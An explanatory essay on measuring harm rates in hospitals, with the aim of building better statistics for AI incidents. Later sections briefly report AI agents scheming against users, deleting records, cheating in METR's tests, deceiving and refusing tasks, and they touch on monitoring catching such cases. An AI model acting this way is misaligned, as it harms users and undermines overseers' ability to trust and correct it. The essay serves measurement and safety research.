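# Harm rates per admission, procedure or dose as a model for AI accident statistics

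## What is a harm rate, and what is it a rate of?

A harm rate is the number of harmful events in an activity divided by the amount of that activity. Hospitals report injuries per 100 admissions or per 1,000 days of care, and road safety researchers divide crashes by miles driven. Patient safety, the field that studies injuries from medical care, has used such rates for decades. Most statistics on accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) are still plain counts of reported incidents, which rise with use as well as with danger. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated driving system that drives more miles or serves more people has more chances to crash, so the number of crashes that companies report to the US road-safety regulator does not show which system is riskier.

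The raw count is the number of harmful events on record, regardless of how much activity produced them. Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could have happened, such as admissions, doses or miles. The harm rate is the raw count divided by a unit of exposure, called the denominator, and it is meaningless without a stated unit. Analysts usually multiply the rate by 100 or 1,000 to make it easier to read, so 0.04 becomes "4 per 100".

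The denominator of a harm rate should count only cases in which the harm could have happened. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson from the epidemiology course of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the example of ovarian cancer. The denominator should include only women, and ideally only women who still have their ovaries, though epidemiologists rarely have the data for that. Similarly, suppose ten patients develop infected surgical wounds in a hospital with 1,000 admissions and 200 operations. That is 1 infection per 100 admissions but 5 per 100 operations. The first rate is lower only because it includes 800 patients who had no surgical wound to infect.

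### Shares, counts per admission and counts per day

People use the word "rate" for quantities that behave quite differently, as one dataset shows. Wolf, Verri and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery*, searched the hospital records of 174 surgical patients aged 70 or over in Ulm, Germany, for adverse events. These are injuries caused by medical care and not by the patient's illness, whether or not anyone made an error. The team found 348 adverse events in 131 of the patients.

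Of the 174 admissions, 131 (75.3%) had at least one adverse event. There were 348 adverse events in total, or 200 per 100 admissions. The team also reported 155.9 adverse events per 1,000 patient-days, where a patient-day is one patient spending one day in hospital. The Ulm figures imply about 2,230 patient-days, or nearly 13 days per patient.

A rate of 200 adverse events per 100 admissions is an average of two events per patient, though it can be misread as a percentage. It has no upper limit. The average does not describe a typical patient, since 43 of the 174 had no adverse event and the others averaged 2.7 each. The share of patients with at least one adverse event cannot exceed 100%, because it counts each patient at most once.

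Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, which sets out a widely used method for finding harm in patient records, recommend the share as a convenient figure for lay leaders but warn that it responds less to improvement. If the staff at Ulm had prevented every injury after each patient's first, the count would have dropped from 348 to 131 and the events per 100 admissions from 200 to 75, but the share would have stayed at 75.3% because it counts each harmed patient only once.

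According to *Measures of Risk*, some epidemiologists reserve the word "rate" for measures per unit of time, by analogy with a speedometer, while others apply it loosely to any proportion. Under the stricter definition, only the figure per patient-day is a rate. The "attack rate" of an outbreak is a proportion, such as 20 of 130 people falling ill after a picnic. Patient-safety researchers mostly follow the loose usage, which is another reason to state the unit every time.

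Time matters most when some people spend much longer at risk than others. Drug trials usually report the share of patients who had a given side effect, but *Important Considerations for Signal Detection and Evaluation*, a guide to analysing trial data, warns that this share can mislead when one group takes its drug for longer. Suppose ten patients develop a rash in each of two groups of 100, and one group took its drug for three months and the other for six. The share is 10% in both, but the rates are roughly 3.3 and 1.7 rashes per 100 patient-months. The guide suggests events per patient-month as one remedy, which works if the risk is about the same from month to month. If the rash only appears in the first week, the extra three months add patient-months but no risk, and the share is the fairer comparison.

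### How the unit can reverse a ranking

Consider two hospitals with the following figures for one year.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms (raw count) | 40 | 60 |
| Admissions | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Patient-days | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Average stay | 5 days | 3 days |
| Harms per 100 admissions | 4 | 3 |
| Harms per 1,000 patient-days | 8 | 10 |

Hospital B is worse by raw count, better per admission and worse per patient-day, and all of the arithmetic is correct. The average stay connects the two rates:

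harms per admission = harms per patient-day × average stay in days

Hospital A has 0.008 × 5 = 0.04 harms per admission, and Hospital B has 0.010 × 3 = 0.03. The daily rate is 1.25 times as high in B, but patients stay 1.67 times as long in A, so A has the higher rate per admission. The ranking flips whenever the ratio of the stays is larger than the ratio of the daily rates.

Which hospital is more dangerous depends on what someone wants to know. A patient about to be admitted cares about harm over the whole stay and would choose B. A manager who wants to know the expected harm per occupied bed-day would worry about B. Lin and colleagues make this point in a heading, "The Denominator Defines the Question". Neither rate shows which hospital gives better care. B may send patients home early, which removes the low-risk last days of recovery from its patient-days and raises its daily rate. A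 may admit sicker people, who stay longer and receive more treatment.

The same pattern occurs in real hospitals. *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico* (Gutierrez‐Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson, 2026) reviewed 3,354 discharges from three hospitals in the state of San Luis Potosí.

| | Public teaching hospital | Public non-teaching hospital | Private hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharges reviewed | 1,587 | 754 | 1,013 |
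| Adverse events | 823 | 471 | 485 |
| Patients with at least one | 34.2% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Adverse events per 100 admissions | 51.8 | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Adverse events per 1,000 patient-days | 57.5 | 86.9 | 103.2 |

Each hospital is the worst of the three on some line of the table. The teaching hospital has the most adverse events, the non-teaching hospital has the most per admission, and the private hospital has the most per patient-day although it has the fewest per admission. Length of stay explains the reversal again. Dividing one rate by the other gives average stays of about 9.0 days in the teaching hospital, 7.2 in the non-teaching hospital and 4.6 in the private one. (The paper's own commentary has the non-teaching hospital's stays as shorter than the private hospital's, but its data point the other way.)

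The same table shows a smaller reversal. The teaching hospital harmed a slightly smaller share of its patients than the private hospital did, but it had more adverse events per 100 admissions because the patients it harmed averaged 1.5 events each, against 1.35 at the private hospital. The gap in the share of patients harmed is only one percentage point, which is too small to rely on when one physician reviewed nearly all the records and a nurse who checked a sample of 35 initially agreed with him on 30. The daily rates at the two hospitals differ by nearly a factor of two, which is much harder to attribute to one reviewer's judgement.

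### Error, harm and severity

The numerator of a harm rate needs to be defined as carefully as the denominator. An error is a failure in the process of care, such as a missed dose, while a harm is an injury. Most errors cause no injury, and many injuries occur without an error.

The study *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995) measured both halves of that statement. Researchers followed 379 admissions to three medical units of a Boston hospital over 51 days. They found 530 errors in 10,070 medication orders, more than half of which involved a missing dose, and 25 injuries from drugs. Only five of the injuries were associated with an error, so fewer than 1% of the errors did any harm. Eliminating medication errors would still have left 20 injuries, presumably in large part side effects of correctly prescribed drugs. The hospital had about 140 medication errors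 and 6.6 drug injuries per 100 admissions, so reporting the error rate as a harm rate would overstate harm about twentyfold. *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit* reports an even wider gap, with 780 errors and 12.6 drug injuries per 100 admissions.

Errors are also a misleading denominator. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared a children's hospital before and just after it replaced paper prescriptions with software. The study counted prescribing errors that had harmed a child, 14 in the paper period and 26 in the first 70 days of the software, and divided each count by four different denominators.

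| Harmful prescribing errors | Paper | First 70 days of software |
|---|---|---|
| Per 1,000 errors | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Per 1,000 medication orders | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| Per 1,000 patient-days | 2.66 | 3.10 |
| Per 100 admissions | 0.79 | 1.13 |

Of these rates, only the one per 1,000 errors improved, because total errors rose from 1,399 to 2,942, faster than harmful errors did. By that measure a hospital can look safer when its doctors make more harmless mistakes. The share of patients harmed also fell, from 11 of 1,686 in the paper period to 10 of 2,096 in the software period, even though harmful errors per admission rose. The confidence intervals overlap on every line of the table, and the counts are too small to show whether the software changed the amount of harm. A hospital could still have reported either an improvement or a worsening from the same data, depending on the rate it chose.

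Anyone measuring a harm rate has to decide what counts as harm. Griffin and Resar count physical injuries that medical care causes or contributes to, if they call for extra monitoring, treatment or time in hospital, or end in death. They leave out psychological harm and, as far as possible, harm from care that a patient should have had but did not get. They would count a stroke caused by a blood-thinning drug that made the patient's brain bleed, but not one caused by a failure to treat high blood pressure.

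Severity then has to accompany the rate, because a single total adds a bout of nausea to a death. Griffin and Resar sort harms into five categories, lettered E to I:

- E: temporary harm that needed an intervention
- F: temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one
- G: permanent harm
- H: harm that needed an intervention to keep the patient alive
- I: death

Their scheme uses the letters A to D for errors that did no harm, and they do not count those errors. In Ulm, Wolf and colleagues used C and D for mild injuries that needed no intervention, and 68 of their 348 adverse events were in those two categories. Excluding those 68 lowers the rate for the same patients from 200 to 161 adverse events per 100 admissions.

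Even at 161, the Ulm figure is three times the Mexican one of 53, but an adverse event contributed to the death of a larger share of patients in Mexico: 179 of 3,354, or 5.3%, compared with 3 of 174, or 1.7%, in Ulm. The Ulm team recorded nine adverse events in the death category, or 5.2 per 100 admissions, but all nine involved the same three patients, so that rate is not comparable with the Mexican 5.3%. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two places, because the Ulm patients were older and had all had surgery, three deaths are very few, and the Ulm reviewers typically spent 60 to 90 minutes on a record, while the Mexican reviewer first screened each one under a 20-minute limit. But the totals alone would suggest that Ulm was by far the more dangerous place to be a patient, and the death figures don't support that.

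### The units of an AI agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. An action is one step in the agent's environment, such as running a command or sending a message. A run is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and its stored record is a transcript. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, calls a run a "trial". A turn is one reply by the model within a conversation. Agents typically work over many turns, so an early mistake can affect the rest. An agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a booking website. The agent makes two runs with 60 turns and 90 actions between them, works for three hours in total and deletes the customer records once. That is one harm per task, per 2 runs, per 60 turns, per 90 actions or per 3 agent-hours, and choosing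 which of these to divide by is harder than it is for hospitals. Researchers already mix these units when they describe how agents behave. In one set of findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts at a task, several agents wrote in about 30% of their messages that the task could not be solved, and two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns despite instructions to do so in every turn.

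## Why do raw counts of incidents mislead?

A raw count of incidents depends on how much activity there was, how often that activity caused harm, and how many of the harms somebody noticed and wrote down. The three multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × recorded share

The recorded share is the fraction of harms that were recorded. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors and argues that nobody can reliably tell from a voluntary database which of them has changed.

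Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks in a year and do harm in one of every 1,000, and people record 2% of those harms. That makes 1,000 harms and 20 recorded incidents. If the count rises to 40 the next year, any of the last four rows below could explain the increase.

| | Tasks | Harms per 1,000 tasks | Harms | Recorded share | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
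| Use doubles | 2 million | 1 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Agents become twice as harmful | 1 million | 2 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Recording improves | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Agents become safer but use grows fivefold | 5 million | 0.4 | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

In the last row, each task is less than half as dangerous as before, yet both the incident count and the actual number of harms have doubled. The count accurately reflects the rise in total harm, but it is misleading as a measure of how dangerous the agents are.

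Dividing incidents by the number of tasks corrects for changes in use, but not for changes in recording. If only use doubles, the rate is 2 recorded incidents per 100,000 tasks in both years, which correctly shows no change. If only recording improves, the rate can rise from 2 to 4, making the agents look twice as dangerous when they are not.

### How much harm hospitals miss

Medicine has good evidence on the share of injuries that gets recorded, because researchers can search patients' files for injuries that nobody reported. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *‘Global Trigger Tool’ Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, tried three methods on the same 795 patient records from three large US hospitals. The first was each hospital's own voluntary reporting system. The second was the Patient Safety Indicators, a US government tool that screens hospitals' discharge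 codes for signs of injury. The third was the trigger tool that Griffin and Resar describe, in which nurses and pharmacists check the file for clues, such as an order for an antidote, and a physician confirms any harm.

The three methods together found 393 adverse events. The trigger tool found 354 of them, the discharge codes 35 and the voluntary reports 4. The two methods that US hospitals commonly relied on therefore missed about 90% of the known harm. With voluntary reports alone, the hospitals would have had 0.5 adverse events per 100 admissions, when the combined figure was 49. (The three counts add up to exactly 393, so either no two methods found the same event or the team credited each event to only one of them.)

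Griffin and Resar were both on the team, so it was partly testing its own tool. But the team also had separate reviewers at one hospital read each patient's full file. Judged against that review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an adverse event, the discharge codes 5.8%, and the voluntary reports none. These hospitals had established, externally recognised safety programmes, so neglect probably doesn't explain the missed events. Even 393 is probably too low, since every method depended on staff having written something in the file.

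The records date from 2004, and hospitals seem to have improved since. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that hospitals' incident and surveillance systems had captured about half of the harms its reviewers identified in the files of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Staff often did not regard the missing events as harm, or said that recording them was not standard practice. According to TechTarget, hospitals missed 49% of harms in this review and 86% in a 2012 one. If both figures are right, the recorded share rose from 14% to 51%, which would multiply the count by 3.6 even with the same patients and injuries.

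### Why a safety body may welcome more reports

Because staff leave so many incidents unreported, health officials often welcome a rising count. National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England reported 12.8% more patient safety incidents in the winter of 2013–14 than a year earlier, and NHS England's press release, *Patient safety incident reporting continues to improve* (2014), presented the increase as a sign of openness. NHS Digital's *Patient safety incidents reported* (2019) describes a national indicator whose stated aim is for reports to increase.

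A hospital with many incident reports may simply be one where staff mention near misses. Hospitals learn from reports, but staff are thought to file them only if they expect somebody to fix the problem and not to punish them. Most reports also concern minor matters. Staff in England recorded 804,069 incidents in the first three months of 2026, and 94% of those with a harm grade involved little or no physical harm, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). Rates among acute trusts, the organisations that run general hospitals, ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed-days. One trust is unlikely to be 14 times as dangerous as another, and NHS England warns that a low figure may reflect under-recording.

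However, the number of reports cannot warn of declining safety if every rise is treated as good news. NHS England (2021) is more careful than the 2014 press release. It rules out reading an increase in reports as a fall in safety or a decrease as an improvement. The 12.8% rise would show better reporting only if the amount of care and the danger per patient had stayed roughly constant, which the count cannot establish.

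Deaths are hard to overlook, so counting only the most serious events might avoid the problem. England's recent change of recording system is a useful test. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares average monthly records under the old national system and its replacement.

| Physical harm | Old system, per month | New system, per month | Change |
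|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

After a change of software, records of fatal incidents rose the most, more than doubling, while records of harmless ones barely moved. NHS England considers a real rise in harm unlikely. Its possible explanations include the loss of a checking step before the data became available, less accurate grading by staff new to the system, and less attention to recording harmless incidents. It has not established how much each contributed.

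Denominators can also contain clerical errors. NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* (2026) corrects an error in which its analysts had left two months of ambulance contacts out of the three-month total. If the months were about equally busy, the uncorrected rates for ambulance trusts were about three times too high.

### How news becomes an AI incident count

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of cases in which AI systems have caused or nearly caused harm. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, it had 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and the yearly figure stayed under 100 until 2022. Human editors review each submission, and much of the material comes from journalists. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. The monitor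 recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had in all of 2025, and averaged 326 a month over six months. Both projects track AI incidents worldwide, but the OECD's monthly average is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's for 2025.

Stanford HAI also reports a survey of businesses, which does not depend on press coverage. The share of organisations that had experienced an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, so the survey does show some change. Overall, though, the change looks much less dramatic than the 55% rise in the raw count in one year.

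*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) notes that journalists choose stories that are new, emotive or deadly. A coding agent that deletes somebody's files is usually none of these. Counts also depend on editors' effort. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) explained that an editor had been searching Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents the project had previously missed. Any increase in the Balkan count from that search would come from recording a larger share of incidents.

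The databases also have no natural unit to count, whereas a hospital can count injured patients. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could enter it as one incident or as one for each family. They face the same choice when a chatbot gives thousands of users the same kind of false answer. A single entry in the OECD monitor, *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), covers $893 million of losses in the United States and £1.28 billion of fraud in the United Kingdom.

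Shaffer Shane and his co-authors tried to avoid relying on press reports by collecting screenshots and shared chat logs that users had posted on X. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system seemed to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursued goals its users or developers did not intend, or behaved in a related way. When newspapers covered the study, the OECD monitor filed the coverage as one incident, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The entry lists 15 articles, all about the same study. The monitor's software labelled 14 as reports of an incident and one as a report of a hazard, on the ground that no direct harm had occurred.

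The study by Shaffer Shane and colleagues illustrates the three-factor identity well because the team tried to control for one factor, users' readiness to report. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. If those posts are a fair measure of readiness to report, growing attention explains a factor of 1.7 and leaves a factor of about 2.9. That remainder combines greater use of AI agents with any change in how they behave. If people used agents 2.9 times as much in March as in October, the harm rate did not change. Dividing the incidents by the 183,420 transcripts the team analysed gives 0.4%, which is not the harm rate in ordinary use because the team found the transcripts by searching for posts with words related to scheming.

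Companies could supply far better records than the press, but they mostly don't. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand a written account of harm in court, so the firms that best understand a failure have the strongest reason not to describe it. Laws in the European Union and California require reports of only the most serious cases. McGregor would like AI developers to copy aviation, where staff report failures because the system exists to prevent a repeat and not to assign blame. If developers did this, the number of recorded incidents would presumably jump, as it did in English hospitals.

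### A comparison with mandatory crash reports

California makes it possible to check a press-based count against a much fuller one. Every company that tests self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year, and faces penalties if it doesn't. Abraham and her co-authors compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the overlap as 85 months, although those dates span 74.)

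The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Late reporting does not explain the mismatch. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, at two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

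They also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", using the level and trend of the count. They did this separately for the two sources, which agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. The usual summary of such a comparison is Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the sources achieved:

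(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

In the database, 54% of the months fell in the phase for no known incidents, but the state had at least one collision in every month that the team classified. A method for detecting abrupt shifts found three in the database and five in the state's reports, and only two coincided. The shifts missing from the database include one in 2023 that the team links to the suspension of operations at the self-driving company Cruise.

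Small counts explain some of this weak correlation. Suppose there are 10 collisions a month on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists cover one in ten at random. The expected correlation between the press count and the full count would be only about 0.47. The two sources also cover somewhat different events, since the database includes a few incidents outside California and some with Teslas, which a human driver supervises. Still, the observed correlation of 0.123 is far below 0.47, and the most natural explanation is that crashes enter the database according to how newsworthy they are.

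Abraham and colleagues used the mileage reports to calculate a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024 the number of incidents was flat, with a slope of −0.007 a month, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month. They conclude that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, accounts for the volume of incidents. However, the decline has a p-value of 0.274, so a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant. The figures give no sign that the cars became more dangerous per mile, but they are too noisy to show that the cars became safer. Establishing a low crash rate per mile takes a very large amount of driving. For most AI systems nobody publishes an equivalent of the mileage reports, so even an inconclusive trend like this one cannot be calculated.

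### How a blog post became a "study"

On 2 February 2026 the AI Incident Database published a regular blog post, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which listed 108 new entries, some of them about events from earlier years. The entries appeared under a heading that described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Deepfakes are AI-generated imitations of real people's faces or voices. Four days later the *Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds", and the trade site TechCentral.ie followed with *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026).

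Deepfake fraud may well be growing, and the post gave real examples of it. But the post was an editor's roundup of three months of additions, and it did not measure how many people encounter such scams or how the chance that a scam reaches the news has changed. Abraham's team, which includes McGregor, presents the story as a warning that the public badly wants such verdicts and that they need care. Readers of the AI Incident Database had been reminded that its entries are only a fraction of what happens. Two months later, an essay by McGregor listed the *Guardian* article among the project's achievements.

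The episode also shows how news coverage of incident counts can increase the counts. Entries come from news reports, an editor describes a pattern in the entries, newspapers report the pattern, and the new articles become material for automated collectors such as the OECD monitor.

### METR's list of agent incidents

The best-known collection of AI agent incidents is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, and grades each one for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived. The page doesn't report how much use the cases came from, whether in tasks, runs, users or hours, so readers cannot calculate a harm rate from them.

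The count depends heavily on where the cases came from. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, and METR chose them as the most interesting after a quick review. It had found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests, so a different rule for inclusion could have tripled the list. Another 21 came from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. Anthropic's share of the list largely reflects how much it discloses, and a rival that published nothing would not appear at all. A developer can also find more incidents by widening its search of transcripts, as Anthropic has done, even if its agents have not changed.

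METR observes that none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is encouraging about these cases but weak evidence about agents in general, because an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to be on the list. METR also cautions that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called on companies to track incidents systematically. If they agree, the number of known incidents should rise sharply, and the rise will be very easy to misread unless companies also publish how much their agents are doing.

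## How do hospitals measure harm per admission and per patient-day?

Hospital staff report so few injuries that researchers measure harm rates by having reviewers go through patients' files. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) gives the best-known early figure, from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. The team reviewed 30,121 randomly chosen records from 1984 at 51 hospitals in New York State. Nurses and records analysts checked each file for 18 warning signs. If a file had at least one, two physicians independently judged whether medical care had injured the patient. They counted an injury only if it prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge.

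By that definition, 3.7% of admissions involved an adverse event. Thomas, Studdert and colleagues (2000), in *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care in Utah*, applied similar methods to 15,000 discharges from Utah and Colorado in 1992 and found 2.9%. Later writers, including Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, quote these results as 3.7 and 2.9 adverse events per 100 admissions, but strictly speaking they are the percentages of patients who had an adverse event. In the Harvard project's second report, *The nature of adverse events in hospitalized patients* (1991), the 1,133 cases behind the 3.7% are 1,133 patients, and reviewers who use this method generally record only each patient's worst injury.

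### The Global Trigger Tool

A study of 30,000 files can produce a figure for a whole state, but a single hospital needs a method it can repeat every few weeks, such as the Global Trigger Tool that Griffin and Resar describe. Every two weeks, the hospital draws ten random files of adults who stayed at least 24 hours, excluding psychiatric and rehabilitation patients. Reviewers wait until 30 days after discharge because a readmission within that time is one of the clues to possible harm.

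Two reviewers, usually nurses, separately search each patient's file for about 50 clues to possible harm, called "triggers", such as a blood transfusion or a fall. Some triggers apply to every patient, and others only to patients who had surgery, intensive care, emergency care or a baby. When reviewers find a trigger, they read more closely to see whether the patient was harmed. Blood sugar below 50 mg/dl, for example, counts as harm only if the patient had symptoms such as shakiness or lethargy. The two reviewers compare their findings and agree on a list of harms. A physician, who normally has not read the file, questions them and makes the final decision on the number and severity of harms.

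Reviewers spend at most 20 minutes on a file, however long it is. Early testers tended to pick short, easy files, which made the sample unrepresentative. The limit removes the incentive to do this, but reviewers will miss some harm in the longest files, which belong to the patients who spent the most time in hospital.

Griffin and Resar ask hospitals to present adverse events in three ways. They recommend adverse events per 1,000 patient-days for tracking harm over time, and adverse events per 100 admissions because managers find that figure easier to understand. The third measure is the share of admissions with at least one adverse event. Resar, in *Reflections on the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) Global Trigger Tool*, put the typical results at about 90 per 1,000 patient-days, 40 per 100 admissions and 30% of admissions. He used these numbers to check whether a hospital's reviewers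 were doing the job properly and cautioned against treating them as a benchmark. He also usually discounted a hospital's first four to six results as practice.

A batch of ten files is a very small sample. At 40 adverse events per 100 admissions, a hospital should expect four in each batch, but chance alone would put the count between one and eight about 95% of the time, so the measured rate could range from 10 to 80 per 100 admissions with no change in the quality of care. A year's 240 files would contain about 96 adverse events. If the hospital then prevented a quarter of all harm, the next year's count would be about 72, a drop that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The real uncertainty is larger, because several harms often happen to the same patient.

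Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, followed this routine for four years in Linköping, Sweden. In 960 files they found 271 adverse events, or 28.2 per 100 admissions and 33.2 per 1,000 patient-days. The rate did not change significantly, although the hospital had introduced infection-control programmes and rapid response teams in those years. The researchers suspect that the hospital was slow to put the measures into practice. But they found only about 68 adverse events a year, so they could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

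### Why the figures rose tenfold

Kennerly and colleagues (2014), in *Characterization of Adverse Events Detected in a Large Health Care Delivery System*, applied a version of the trigger tool to 9,017 records over five years. They found 38.1 adverse events per 100 discharges, about ten times the Harvard figure, and 61.4 per 1,000 patient-days. Of the patients, 32.1% had at least one adverse event.

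In *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022) pooled 54 trigger-tool studies covering 194,470 admissions and found 30.0 adverse events per 100 admissions. Rates in the individual studies ranged from 2.5 to 140. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result is expected to fall, was 5.4 to 164.7.

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023), by a team under David Bates, is the most direct successor to the Harvard project. It covers a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Nurses screened the files with triggers, and physicians confirmed each case. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals ranged from fewer than 100 beds to more than 700, and the study used the trigger tool's definition of harm. The team found 978 adverse events, or 34.8 per 100 admissions. At least one adverse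 event occurred in 23.6% of admissions.

| | Care given in | Admissions | Share with an adverse event | Adverse events per 100 admissions | Adverse events per 1,000 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues | New York, 1984 | 30,121 | 3.7% | – | – |
| Thomas and colleagues | Utah and Colorado, 1992 | 15,000 | 2.9% | – | – |
| Rutberg and colleagues | Linköping, 2009–12 | 960 | 20.5% | 28.2 | 33.2 |
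| Kennerly and colleagues | United States, over five years | 9,017 | 32.1% | 38.1 | 61.4 |
| *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* | Massachusetts, 2018 | 2,809 | 23.6% | 34.8 | – |
| Eggenschwiler and colleagues | 26 countries, pooled | 194,470 | 26% | 30.0 | 48.3 |

Every study uses admissions as the denominator, so the rise must come from the numerator. A little of the rise comes from measuring the number of harms instead of the share of patients harmed. The share of patients harmed is still 8.7 times Harvard's in Kennerly's study and 6.4 times Harvard's in the Massachusetts study.

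Much more of the difference comes from the definition of harm. The Harvard reviewers counted only injuries that prolonged the stay or left a disability at discharge, while the trigger tool counts any physical injury that needed extra monitoring or treatment. Fierce Healthcare attributed the low 1991 figure to the narrower criteria, and the Massachusetts numbers support that explanation. Reviewers there rated 316 of the 978 adverse events as serious or worse, meaning the patient at least needed substantial intervention or took longer to recover. Counting only those gives 11.2 per 100 admissions, which is still three times the Harvard figure, though the two thresholds are not identical and some patients had more than one serious event.

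Deaths are harder to redefine, and they did not rise tenfold as the total did. Brennan and colleagues estimated that adverse events contributed to 13,451 deaths among 2.67 million patients, or 0.50%. The Massachusetts team found seven deaths in 2,809 admissions, or 0.25%. Seven deaths are too few to show that hospitals became safer, since the true share could plausibly be from 0.1% to 0.5%. But if the death rate had risen tenfold, the team would have found about 140.

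In a Swedish study, *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?*, Unbeck, Schildmeijer and colleagues (2013) gave the same 350 files of orthopaedic patients to two teams. One team used the Harvard screening list and the other the trigger tool, but both counted any unintended harm from health care. The first team found 155 adverse events and the second 137. Using the Harvard list with this broad definition, the first team found harm in 29.7% of patients, eight times the share in New York. Orthopaedic patients are at higher risk than most, but even vascular surgery, the riskiest specialty in New York in 1984, had a rate of only 16.1%.

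The same experiment shows that the harm count depends heavily on who searches the files. Those totals come from a final round in which each team judged the harms that only the other team had found. Before that round, the Harvard-list team had counted 151 harms and the trigger-tool team 99. The trigger-tool team's nurse spent longer on each file, a median of eight minutes against three, but she was new to the hospital's record system and orthopaedic routines. Most of the harms her team missed were mild, such as urinary retention and drips that had leaked into the surrounding tissue.

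Eggenschwiler and colleagues found a similar pattern across hospitals. Studies with experienced record reviewers averaged 40.9 adverse events per 100 admissions, compared with 12.4 in studies with inexperienced reviewers. The studies covered different hospitals, so experience may not explain the whole gap. Still, a hospital that switched to experienced reviewers could see its measured harm rate triple without any change in care. Griffin and Resar therefore advise keeping the same reviewers for as long as possible.

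They also tell reviewers not to ask whether a harm was preventable, because the answer changes as medicine improves and would distort the trend. The answer also varies between reviewers. In the studies that Eggenschwiler and colleagues collected, the share of adverse events judged preventable ranged from 7% to 93%.

### Harm that patients arrive with

In Kennerly's study, 37.9% of the adverse events were already present when the patient arrived. A patient might come in with an infection from an operation elsewhere, or bleeding from a blood thinner that a family doctor prescribed. Griffin and Resar instruct reviewers to include such cases because the tool is meant to measure the harm patients experience from medical care, regardless of where they received it. They expected these cases to make up less than 10% of the total.

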